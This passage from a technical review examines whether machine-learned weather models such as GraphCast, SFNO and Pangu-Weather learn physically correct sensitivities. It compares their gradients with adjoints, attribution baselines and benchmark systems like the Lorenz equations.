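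A more transparent model would not remove the need for a baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that even in a plain weighted sum, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the contribution of input i is wᵢxᵢ only if the baseline is zero. In general it is wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), where xᵢ′ is the baseline value of that input, so the contribution has no definite value without a baseline.

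### Four explanations of one warm year

Mamalakis and colleagues showed how much this matters with a small climate network. They used 80 simulations of 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The network received a map of one simulated year's average temperature, divided into 10,512 cells, and predicted that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. Averaging removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño, which occur at different times in different simulations, and leaves the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. On simulations the network had not seen, its average error was about 0.07 degrees.

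Given one simulation's map for 2022, the network predicted 15.4 degrees. The researchers explained that prediction with integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, using four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output there | Difference to explain | Where the attribution was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | A broad band from 55° south to 55° north, and parts of Antarctica |
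| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, above all the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America and the same two oceans |

Both maps are defensible explanations of the same prediction. The first shows roughly that the Earth is not frozen because the tropics and subtropics store the sun's heat. The second shows which regions contributed to the network's prediction that the world had warmed since the nineteenth century. The Himalayas stand out in the second map but hardly matter in the first, and the opposite is true of much of the deep tropics.

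The Arctic warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but received almost no attribution, possibly because its temperature varies too much from year to year to be a good indicator of the global trend. The network also gave little weight to a strong pattern of the El Niño cycle in the tropical Pacific in the simulated 2025. This was correct, because its task was to ignore natural fluctuations.

The zero baseline is the weakest of the four because the network never saw a planet at 0 °C everywhere, so its output for that input is an extrapolation. Some methods, including input times gradient and the usual forms of relevance propagation, use this baseline automatically. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to always state the baseline and to use the same one when they compare methods. Their two methods gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, but the network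 had only 13 hidden neurons and behaved almost like a weighted sum of its inputs, so the methods may not agree as closely on a model like GraphCast.

Higgs and colleagues suggest the average weather for the date, a reference forecast or another ensemble member as possible baselines for a storm forecast. The average would help explain why the model forecasts a storm at all, and another ensemble member would help explain why one run deepens the storm and another does not. Saliency needs no baseline, and it can be compared with an independent calculation from the adjoint of a physics-based model. Attributions of a global forecast have no ready-made calculation to compare them with.

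## Do the models' sensitivities match those of physics-based models?

Two detailed comparisons of a network's gradients with a physics-based adjoint gave very different results. SFNO's sensitivities for the winds of cyclone Xynthia 36 hours ahead looked much like those of COAMPS, a regional model from the US Naval Research Laboratory. GraphCast's sensitivities for the temperature at one point in the jet stream six hours ahead had features that make no physical sense. The tests differed in so many ways that both findings may be right.

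### Cyclone Xynthia

The storm Xynthia formed south of the Azores at the end of February 2010, on the edge of an atmospheric river. Within two days it reached western France with winds above 30 metres per second, and it killed more than 50 people in western Europe. In 2014 James Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS to find out which parts of the early weather had mattered most to the storm. Jorge Baño-Medina of CW3E, a weather research centre in San Diego, later repeated the calculation with SFNO, working with colleagues who included Doyle.

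The target was the average kinetic energy of the wind over a box covering the Bay of Biscay:

J = (1/N) Σ ½(u² + v²)

N is the number of grid points in the box. The team ran SFNO forward for six steps of six hours, then backpropagated the gradient of J through all six steps to the 73 variables of the starting state. This took minutes on a single processor.

Both models were sensitive to moisture in the same filament of air, about 40 kilometres wide, which ran inside the atmospheric river from west of the Azores towards Portugal. More moisture in the filament strengthens the winds over the Bay of Biscay a day and a half later, while more moisture beside it weakens them, so the storm responds to the contrast between the two. In both models, the temperature sensitivities lined up along the river, and the sensitivities to north-south wind formed the same S-shaped pattern off Portugal. SFNO's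 sensitivity maps were smoother and had lower peaks, but the totals over the whole map were similar.

SFNO also responded to humidity high in the atmosphere. The CW3E team knows of no physical principle that would connect this humidity with the low-level winds 36 hours later, and suspects a spurious correlation. SFNO depended far more on geopotential than on any other variable, and the team found the same dependence in two typhoons. This dependence can't be compared with COAMPS, because COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables.

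Next they changed the starting weather in the direction of the gradient:

Δx = s · w · ∂J/∂x

Here w is the squared difference between the forecast and starting values of each variable, and s = 0.4 keeps the changes about as large as ordinary errors in an analysis, at most around 1 metre per second or 1 degree. The changes raised the storm's kinetic energy, which exceeded 200 m²/s² in the unchanged forecast, by up to 70 m²/s². Reversing their sign lowered it by about as much.

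The strengthening is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any network would forecast a stronger storm after this treatment. To first order, J changes by Σ s · w · (∂J/∂x)², which cannot be negative. The shape of the response is more informative, and it resembled the one in COAMPS. The pressure changes were smaller than in COAMPS, which the team takes as a sign that SFNO does not link its variables fully consistently.

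SFNO's training data run from 1979 to 2015 and include the storm Xynthia. The team replies that it was checking relationships between variables, not forecast accuracy, and that only one training sample in 10,000 contained the storm, which covered 0.06% of the globe. That is too little to have shaped the parameters much. The team adds that a network that had overfitted to the storm would probably show unphysical patterns. These are good reasons to doubt that SFNO memorised the storm, but they don't show that the agreement would hold for weather unlike the training data. A storm from after 2015 would have been a better test and would have taken almost no extra work.

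The comparison was also made by eye. COAMPS started from a different analysis, used different grids and levels, and included vertical wind in the kinetic energy. For humidity, the team had to compare relative humidity in SFNO with specific humidity in COAMPS. "Nearly identical" structures in one storm are encouraging, but a score calculated over many storms would be much stronger evidence.

### One point in the jet stream

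Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, asked whether the derivatives of GraphCast or NeuralGCM could serve a more demanding use, as the adjoint in 4D-Var. 4D-Var uses an adjoint to carry the mismatch between a forecast and later observations back to the start of the assimilation window, where it is used to correct the state.

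They began by checking the derivatives themselves. If M is the matrix of derivatives of the model N, then for a small disturbance αp the ratio

‖N(x + αp) − N(x)‖ / ‖M αp‖

should approach 1 as α shrinks, and it did. The forward and backward calculations must also satisfy ⟨M δx, λ⟩ = ⟨δx, Mᵀλ⟩ for any vectors δx and λ. The two sides agreed to 15 digits. Anything strange in the derivatives therefore comes from GraphCast and not from a coding error.

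The physical test started from the weather of 1 January 2022 and changed the eastward wind at a single point in the core of the jet stream, at 250 hPa. It compared GraphCast's response with that of MPAS-A, a physics-based model. After six hours, both models had a wave downstream of the point, but its reach and strength differed, and in a vertical slice the downstream responses had opposite signs. GraphCast also kept a strong response where the disturbance had started. In a jet of 60 metres per second, air travels about 1,300 kilometres in six hours, so the disturbance should have moved on, as it did in MPAS-A.

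Tian and colleagues then ran the calculation backwards, with the temperature at that point as the target:

- **Temperature six hours earlier.** MPAS-A had a wave pattern of sensitivity upstream. GraphCast had no sensitivity anywhere except at the point itself.
- **Eastward wind.** GraphCast's upstream pattern was similar in shape and size to MPAS-A's, but noisy across many levels, with another strong signal at the point.
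- **Humidity.** The upstream pattern reached about as far as in MPAS-A, but was ten times as strong. Much of it lay above the 250 hPa level, where MPAS-A had nothing similar.

NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale atmospheric flow, did better. Its sensitivities showed recognisable upstream patterns, with noise at some levels that Tian and colleagues attribute to its neural-network components.

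GraphCast's design suggests a reason for the response that stays put. Because the network adds its predicted change Y to the present state X, its derivative is

M = I + ∂Y/∂X

The identity matrix I copies every disturbance forward to the same place. For a bump to disappear from its starting point, the network has to predict an equal and opposite change there. It has presumably learned to do this for ordinary weather patterns, which are broad, but it may not do so for a bump at a single grid point, which is unlike anything in ERA5 and finer than the mesh GraphCast uses for its calculations. The identity matrix also appears in the transpose, so the leftover response to wind and the temperature sensitivity at the target point may have the same cause. It cannot explain why the temperature target was so sensitive to wind and humidity at the same point, because I does not connect different variables.

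These faults are serious for data assimilation. Tian and colleagues expect that if 4D-Var used GraphCast's adjoint to assimilate a single observation, it would make noisy corrections far from the instrument. Those corrections might improve the fit to the observation but still damage the forecast elsewhere. Penny, in slides for a data assimilation workshop, calls the general problem an "adjoint crisis" because the gradients of neural networks are often too noisy and too localised for precise work.

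### Why the two tests can disagree

| | Xynthia test | Jet-stream test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Reference | Adjoint of COAMPS, including clouds and deep convection | Adjoint of MPAS-A, without them |
| Target | Average over a box of about 480 grid points | Temperature at one point |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Weather | A rapidly deepening storm | A jet stream on one winter day |
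| Main basis for the verdict | Shape of the patterns | Shape, size and noise |

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, warn that a mismatch in sensitivities between two systems may come from differences in their processes, variables, resolution, starting data or target rather than from the learned gradients. They avoid this problem by testing networks on an idealised fluid whose adjoint they can compute.

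The choice of network probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because GraphCast has also done well against COAMPS. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) presents the two models' sensitivity maps for the rain that flooded California in February 2019 as an example of agreement, with moisture as the input and a lead time of 48 hours. The slides report a correlation of at least 0.7 between machine-learned and physics-based sensitivities across more than 100 cases, but they do not define the correlation. If it compares maps point by point, 0.7 means that one map accounts for about half the variation in the other, so the maps are similar but can still differ considerably.

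A longer lead time may hide the fault at the starting point. Suppose a network wrongly leaves half of a disturbance where it was at every step. After one step, half remains, which is easy to notice. After six steps, less than 2% (0.5⁶) remains, while the disturbances that feed a storm have grown. A 36-hour map could therefore look clean even though every step has the same defect.

The target matters in much the same way. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so when the target is an average over many points, noise that differs from point to point partly cancels. With 480 points and fully independent noise, the noise would shrink by a factor of about 22. Real noise is not fully independent, so it shrinks by less. With a single point as the target, there is no averaging to reduce it.

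Some of the humidity mismatch may come from the reference model. Tian and colleagues used an adjoint of MPAS-A that covers only the motions its grid resolves, because the formulas for clouds, convection and radiation are hard to linearise. Without condensation, an extra gram of vapour per kilogram of air acts mainly by making the air lighter, about as much as 0.17 degrees of warming would. If that gram condenses, it warms the air by about 2.5 degrees, roughly 15 times as much. So a reference without condensation could make a correct humidity sensitivity look ten times too large. SFNO's moisture pattern did match that of COAMPS, which includes condensation.

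That explanation fails for the humidity signal above 250 hPa. At about −50 °C, air there can hold only around a tenth of a gram of vapour per kilogram, too little to cause much heating. A more likely cause is that the network standardises its inputs. Dividing a gradient by humidity's very small typical spread at that height produces a huge sensitivity per gram, even if no realistic change in humidity would affect the forecast much. Multiplying each sensitivity by a realistic change in the input would show whether this happened.

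A cleaner experiment would compare one network with one moist adjoint, varying only the target and the lead time. Until then, the evidence suggests that networks can find roughly the right regions a day or two ahead but may get the fine structure, vertical level and size of the sensitivities wrong. That may be accurate enough for deciding where an aircraft should drop instruments ahead of a storm, but it is not accurate enough for 4D-Var.

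### Beyond the reach of an adjoint

Physics-based adjoints stop being useful after a few days, so researchers want to use network gradients for longer forecasts. Doyle and Lloveras computed GraphCast's five-day sensitivities for Storm Pedro, which flooded parts of France in February 2026. The sensitive regions leaned upstream with height, as they do in adjoint studies, because disturbances that lean against the change of wind with height grow fastest. Sensitivity should also move upstream as the lead time grows. It did in Doyle's COAMPS results, between 36 and 60 hours, and in SFNO's maps for Xynthia, between 24 and 48 hours.

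Doyle and Lloveras conclude that GraphCast's gradients are dynamically consistent and valid to ten days or more. No adjoint can be used to check this, so the claim depends on experts judging that the patterns look right.

A neural network's gradients, like those of a physics-based model, give the effect of a vanishingly small change. Using them to estimate the effect of a larger disturbance assumes that it grows linearly, although the Xynthia study describes backpropagation as free of that assumption. A network's gradients may stay smooth for longer, however. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* found that skilful networks lack the fastest error growth, which is one of the things that makes linear estimates fail. A ten-day gradient may therefore describe GraphCast accurately but describe an atmosphere in which errors grow more slowly than in the real one.

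### Sensitivity to raw observations

GraphDOP, a version of ECMWF's AI-DOP, uses only observations, so its gradients show which measurements a forecast depends on. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) had no matching adjoint to compare these gradients with, so they relied on meteorological judgement and the known behaviour of 4D-Var.

One target was the temperature 12 hours ahead at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, and the input was a satellite channel that senses temperature about three kilometres up. The sensitivities were small early in training, but by the end they formed a clear pattern, strongest to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. Another target was the surface pressure over Ireland on 8 November 2022, as the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived. The one-day forecast depended mostly on water-vapour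 measurements around the storm, just west of Ireland. For the two- and three-day forecasts, the sensitive area lay further west, around the low-pressure systems of the time.

A meteorologist would hope to see this, but it is an easy test. Weather at these latitudes mostly moves from west to east, so a network that had learned only that would pass. GraphDOP's design also limits how far information can travel in each layer, which rules out some of the strangest patterns before any training. Laloyaux and colleagues describe their physical interpretation of the Martin case as arguably speculation.

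They also transferred a standard diagnostic that estimates how much each observation reduced or increased the forecast error:

e(xₐ) − e(x_b) = (xₐ − x_b)ᵀ [M_bᵀ C (N(x_b) − r) + Mₐᵀ C (N(xₐ) − r)]

In GraphDOP, xₐ holds the new observations and x_b the model's earlier forecast of them. N is the forecast model, M_b and Mₐ are its derivatives at x_b and xₐ, r is what later happened, and C sets which errors count. Suppose a toy model doubles its input, the earlier forecast is 8, the observation is 9 and the later truth is 20. The forecast from 8 is 16, with a squared error of 16, and the forecast from 9 is 18, with a squared error of 4. The formula gives 1 × [2 × (−4) + 2 × (−2)] = −12, which equals the change in squared error.

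In early 2023, most types of observation reduced GraphDOP's 12-hour errors. Two satellite channels that mix signals from the surface and the air above increased them. For temperature forecasts around the Antarctic coast one day ahead, weather balloons contributed slightly more than satellites (about 3%, against 2% for the best satellite channel quoted). Four days ahead, the balloons' share fell to about 0.5% and the same channel's rose to 3%. This makes sense because four-day forecasts depend on weather over the ocean, where there are hardly any balloons.

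A bias in the model can distort these figures. For example, GraphDOP is a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada, so warm observations there tend to look helpful because they offset the bias, and cold ones tend to look harmful even when they are accurate.

### Using gradients to change the starting weather

A gradient can also tell a researcher how to change the start of a forecast to make it more accurate. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with a one-degree version of GraphCast. They ran a forecast, measured its error L against ERA5 at every step, and moved the starting state x a little against the gradient:

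x ← x − η ∂L/∂x

They repeated this up to 100 times for each forecast window, lengthening the window in stages from two days to 14. For 732 start times in 2020, the adjusted states cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. An 86% cut makes the root-mean-square error about 63% smaller. In 61 cases with a 32-day window and more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept an anomaly correlation of 0.6 or more for 27.5 days.

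Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim claimed that such starting states exist, and took this as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable beyond the usual two-week limit. That follows only if the adjusted states are closer to the real atmosphere than ERA5 is. The adjustments might instead introduce errors that cancel GraphCast's own.

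The average adjustment somewhat supports the first reading. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that parts of this circulation are too weak in ERA5. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the gain came from changes specific to each date. A steady bias in GraphCast's tropics would also produce a steady, coherent adjustment.

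Vonich and Hakim consider whether their adjusted starting states are adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes calculated to make a network give a chosen answer. They argue against this because adversarial attacks maximise error while their method minimises it. This argument is weak, since an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also minimises an error, measured against that answer. Their test on another model is better evidence: when Pangu-Weather started from the same adjusted states, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input times and no vertical wind, which probably reduced the benefit. Even so, much of the adjustment seems to have worked only in GraphCast.

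### Did the adjustment correct the weather or the model?

Suppose a model multiplies its starting value by 2, so it forecasts 10 from 5. If the outcome is 12, changing the starting value to 6 or the multiplier to 2.4 would correct the forecast, so we can't tell from the error alone which was wrong. A second model that multiplies by 2.5 forecasts 12.5 from 5 and 15 from 6. The new starting value makes its forecast worse, which suggests that the error came from the first model.

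Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, apply this reasoning to 36 start dates in 2017. They first kept the starting weather fixed and adjusted GraphCast separately for each date, by adding small corrections to its internal matrices. Correcting a single matrix, with 1,536 adjustable numbers, cut the ten-day forecast error by 71%. Correcting 64 matrices, with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, cut it by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting weather had. When they adjusted the starting weather and the model together, the total reduction in error hardly depended on how much of the correction came from each.

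They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The procedure changed the starting weather only when this improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, it could change only GraphCast's matrices. The figures below are the average reductions in the RMSE of the height of the 500 hPa surface over ten days.

| Change | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weather, without the referee | 79% | 14% |
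| Starting weather, with the referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting weather with the referee, plus model corrections | 75% | not applicable |

Most of GraphCast's gain therefore did not need a starting state that only GraphCast could use. With the referee, changes to the starting weather alone gave less than half the original improvement, and corrections to the model could supply nearly all the rest. The two contributions can't be fully separated, because the two kinds of correction depend on each other. On the unadjusted starting weather, the model corrections improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. Vonich and Hakim say that the model corrections may partly reflect overfitting to each date, which makes them less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

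The 21% improvement in Pangu-Weather is also not independent confirmation. The procedure kept only changes that lowered Pangu-Weather's error on those same ten days, so some improvement was guaranteed. Because both networks learned from ERA5, a change that exploits a fault they share would lower the error in both. A third model that played no part in the adjustment would be a fairer test, and observations that ERA5 did not use would be fairer still.

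## Can a model forecast well and still have learned the wrong dependencies?

A model can forecast well and still have learned the wrong dependencies, at least in small systems whose equations researchers know exactly. In one experiment with four neural networks, the network with the second-best forecasts was among the worst at relying on the right parts of its input. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in global weather models, where the correct dependencies are uncertain.

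### An invented climate

In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Antonios Mamalakis, Imme Ebert-Uphoff and Elizabeth Barnes invented a climate in which they knew what every input contributed. Each input is a world map of sea-surface temperature at 458 points, expressed as departures from normal. They drew a million random maps in which different parts of the ocean vary together as they do in real observations. The output, which stands for the climate of some region, is a sum with one term per point:

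y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a line with several bends that passes through zero, and neighbouring points have similar lines. Because the terms are only added together, point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), relative to a baseline of normal temperature everywhere.

The researchers trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. On the rest, it explained about 99% of the variation in y, while a linear regression explained 65%. They applied the standard explanation methods to the network and correlated each explanation map with the true contributions. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion (setting one input to zero and rerunning the network) all averaged about 0.8. Saliency averaged about zero, as expected, because it measures sensitivities rather than contributions. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule also did badly, but less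 predictably. In one example it marked the whole Atlantic as raising y when the Atlantic was lowering it.

For occlusion and integrated gradients, nearly all of the shortfall from 1 to 0.8 must come from the network, which predicts y almost perfectly but divides it among the inputs differently from the true formula. Setting xᵢ to zero in the true formula removes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so occlusion would score 1 on the true function, and so would integrated gradients. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, which describes a similar benchmark for image-type networks, argues that once a network is nearly perfect, most of any mismatch reflects the method, but that cannot be right for the invented climate.

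Correlated inputs probably explain much of this. If two neighbouring patches of ocean always have the same temperature, no amount of data can distinguish y = 2x₁ from y = x₁ + x₂. Both formulas forecast perfectly until one patch warms without the other. Forecast skill still helped, since the much less accurate linear regression gave contributions that correlated only about 0.55 with the true ones.

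### Matching each method to its own answer

In the invented climate, no input changes the effect of another. In the atmosphere they constantly do, so Higgs and colleagues turned to the equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection. The first equation describes x, which measures how fast the fluid overturns:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

Here y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, which changes according to

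dy/dt = ρx − y − xz

The third variable, z, measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line, and it follows

dz/dt = xy − βz

With the usual values σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the state traces a butterfly shape, circling in one wing and crossing to the other at irregular intervals. Small disturbances hardly grow within a wing, but in the region between the wings they can determine where the state goes next.

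Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, an interval that an ordinary equation solver covers in 25 steps. Its R² on new data was 0.9999, so it left about one part in 10,000 of the variation unexplained.

The true derivatives follow directly from the equations. The effect of x on the rate of change of y, for example, is ρ − z. This equals 8 when z is 20 and −7 when z is 35, so the same nudge to x pushes y up in one place and down in another. Combining all nine such derivatives over the 25 steps gives the tangent-linear model M, in which Mⱼᵢ is the effect of input i on forecast variable j. Higgs and colleagues then put M into each method's formula in place of the network's gradient:

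| Family | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency | Mⱼᵢ |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation | xᵢ · Mⱼᵢ |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline x′ | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · average of Mⱼᵢ along the line from x′ to x |

These references do not depend on the network, so the comparison is not circular. At 500 sampled states, the size of the network's scores correlated at 0.86–0.99 with the reference for the same family, except under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. The correlation with a reference from the wrong family was only 0.19–0.33.

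Comparing signs was much less informative. The signs agreed with the matching reference in 90–100% of cases, but they still agreed with a mismatched one in 65–76%, because all three references contain the same derivatives. A researcher who checked only whether the signs looked sensible could easily accept a comparison between two different quantities.

### Poor agreement where forecasts are best

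Higgs and colleagues also asked where in the butterfly the network came closest to the physics. They measured the mismatch at each state as one minus the cosine similarity between the network's scores and the matching reference. Cosine similarity compares two patterns regardless of their overall size, giving 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

For six of the seven methods, the mismatch was smallest in the corridor between the wings, where M stretches disturbances most unevenly (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80), but forecast errors were somewhat larger there (rank correlation of 0.23). So the network's dependencies were furthest from the physics in the stable wings, where it forecast best.

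Higgs and colleagues explain this through error growth. Disturbances grow quickly in the corridor, so a network with the wrong derivatives would forecast badly there. In the wings, disturbances barely grow, so networks with many different wrong derivatives forecast equally well. Good scores in calm conditions are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the dynamics.

The geometry of the reference matrix, M, may account for part of the pattern, though. Suppose the network's derivatives have an error of size 1 everywhere, in a pattern unrelated to the truth. Where M has size 10, the cosine similarity is 10/√101, or 0.995. Where it has size 1, the similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71. The network would look much worse in the second place even though its error was the same size in both. M tends to have larger entries where it stretches more unevenly, so this effect would push the results in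 the direction that Higgs and colleagues found. They recognise that agreement follows the geometry of M and not forecast skill, but they read the good agreement in the corridor as a sign that the network learned the dynamics there.

Two simple experiments would help to distinguish the explanations. One is to plot the absolute error of the derivatives alongside the cosine, and the other is to train several networks from different random starting parameters. If the networks' forecasts agreed in the wings but their derivatives did not, the training data must not have determined the derivatives there. Under either explanation, a network with an R² of 0.9999 had the wrong pattern of dependencies over part of its range.

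### Four networks and one layer of fluid

Chen and colleagues compared networks that forecast simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection about equally well. In this type of convection, fluid between a warm lower plate and a cold upper plate forms rising and sinking plumes. They computed the true sensitivities with the adjoint of the same simulation, which avoids the differences between systems that complicate the tests on GraphCast.

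Four networks were trained on the same 50 simulations, with the same loss and optimiser, and tested on 20 others. FNO and AFNO process a field by splitting it into waves, and FourCastNet uses the AFNO design. The Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention, calculating how much each location should draw on others. Swin does this within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and IFactFormer-RB does it along one axis at a time. Over 100 steps, every network's average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true fields.

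The target for the sensitivities was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. The adjoint showed that this temperature depends on a band of fluid some distance away, along the flank of a plume that later flows into the region. Chen and colleagues scored each network's sensitivity map ĝ against the adjoint's map g by cosine similarity and by relative error:

E = ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

| Network | Rank as forecaster | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error | Rank when disturbed |
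|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | close to 2 | 4 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 | 2 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | close to 2 | 3 |

A blank map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of 1, so three of the four networks did worse than a blank map on average. The Swin Transformer broke the band into patches of opposite sign, with far too much sensitivity near the target and little along the path of the plume. One physical score of the forecasts was a possible sign of trouble, as Swin's error in the heat carried by the fluid eventually grew larger than AFNO's, although Swin's fields were more accurate overall. The networks differed in the same way for other target regions and longer lead times.

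The last column comes from a test that does not rely on gradients. Chen and colleagues applied the same disturbances to the simulation and to each network, and compared the responses. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well except for the largest disturbances, so it was a sound reference. Each network also responded much as its own gradients predicted. The gradients therefore described the networks correctly, and the networks had learned the wrong dependencies for the fluid. Such a network would misjudge how uncertainty in the starting state spreads, which ensemble forecasts are meant to estimate.

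Four networks are too few to show that forecast skill and good sensitivities are unrelated, and the network with the best forecasts also had the best sensitivities. But the Swin result shows that forecast skill does not guarantee good sensitivities. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention within windows may break up the sensitivities, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the networks also differ in other ways, such as their number of parameters. The ranking of designs may not carry over to weather models. SFNO is related to FNO, which did badly here, yet its sensitivities for cyclone Xynthia looked much like those of COAMPS.

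### El Niño without an adjoint

Most real forecasting problems have no matching adjoint. For these, Chen and colleagues propose three substitute checks, which they tried on CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño. CTEFNet takes 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields and predicts the temperature of the central equatorial Pacific for the next 24 months, with useful skill up to about 20 months ahead. The researchers calculated what its forecasts depended on for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

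- **Are the sensitivities stable across events?** They averaged the 11 maps and kept only the points that passed a significance test. Leaving out any one event, including the very strong ones of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16, did not change the main structures.
- **Do the gradients predict the network's response to realistic changes?** They altered sea temperature and wind together in three tropical regions, following the patterns observed in each event. The forecast changed by about as much as the gradients implied.
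- **Do the sensitivities fit known mechanisms?** From about nine months before the peak, the forecast depended on warm water in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This matches the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water weakens the trade winds and weaker trade winds let more warm water move east. The forecast also depended on cool water in the tropical North Atlantic, which earlier studies had linked to El Niño.

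The convection experiment shows that the check on the network's own response can establish little. All four networks, including the Swin Transformer, would have passed it, because it compares a network only with itself. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* uses the same kind of comparison for a different type of network, so its results have the same limit. A wrong dependency can also be stable across events, since a network that uses a shortcut will probably use it every time. Keeping only the significant points may even hide faults, because a spurious sensitivity that varies between events drops out of the map.

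Only the comparison with known mechanisms uses outside knowledge. It provides some evidence, because not every network would show a dependence on the distant Atlantic nine months ahead. But scientists identified many of these precursors from the same kind of records that the networks learn from, so a network that had learned only correlations would probably find them too. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation. They could test how reliable the three checks are by running all of them on the convection networks, where the adjoint gives the correct dependencies.

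### Why a small error leaves the derivatives open

Training penalises errors in the forecast values, but a model can have small errors everywhere and still have badly wrong derivatives. The derivatives describe how the forecast changes between neighbouring states. For example, if the true function is f(x) and a network computes f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x), the network is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 10.

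A low forecast error limits how wrong a network's average slope can be between states that are far apart. If the error is at most e at two states a distance d apart, the average slope between them is wrong by at most 2e/d. For example, if the forecast temperature is within half a degree of the truth for two starting states that differ by 10 degrees, the average response between them is wrong by at most 0.1 degrees per degree. If the starting states differ by only 0.1 degrees, the limit is 10 degrees per degree, which is too loose to be useful. This fits what researchers have found in real weather models, whose gradients highlight roughly the right regions but can be unreliable in their fine structure.

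Some changes never occur in the training data, so the data cannot constrain a model's response to them, even over large distances. States of the Lorenz system lie almost exactly on a thin, butterfly-shaped surface. A disturbance that pushes the state off this surface shrinks at a rate of about 14.5 per time unit, so less than 3% of it remains after 0.25 time units. A network's training on states from the surface includes almost no examples of this shrinkage.

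In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks that learned the Lorenz equations with an average error below 5%. The networks reproduced the rate at which disturbances grow along the surface, about 0.9, reasonably well, but they got the rate of shrinking wrong. Over long runs, they produced states with the wrong statistics.

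The researchers then added the true derivatives to the loss:

loss = ‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖dF̂(x) − dF(x)‖²

F is the true step, F̂ is the network's, dF and dF̂ are their matrices of derivatives, and λ sets how much the derivatives count. The networks trained on derivatives were about as accurate as the ordinary ones by the usual measure, but their combined error in the rates of growth and shrinking was 0.05 or less, compared with 9.7 to 22.2 for the ordinary networks, depending on the architecture. In a chaotic system with 127 variables, the best ordinary network got 2 of the first 64 rates right to within 10%, and the best network trained on derivatives got more than half. Training on derivatives failed to give the right long-run statistics for one simple system whose statistics are unusually fragile.

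Correct derivatives at the training states can still go wrong between them. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, therefore compare the derivatives at randomly disturbed states. To leading order, the average penalty is

E‖Ĵ(u + ε) − J(u + ε)‖² ≈ ‖Ĵ(u) − J(u)‖² + η²‖Ĥ(u) − H(u)‖²

J is the matrix of first derivatives, H holds the second derivatives, hats mark the network's versions, and η is the typical size of the random disturbance ε. The formula omits a smaller term that matters less as the network's first derivatives improve. The penalty also corrects how the first derivatives change from place to place, without calculating H. Kang and colleagues tested this on Lorenz's 396-variable system, which mimics interacting large and small scales. When they increased the external forcing beyond its training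 value, networks trained only on first derivatives drifted into violent states that do not occur in the true system. Networks that also learned the second-order behaviour kept realistic statistics.

### From three variables to a global model

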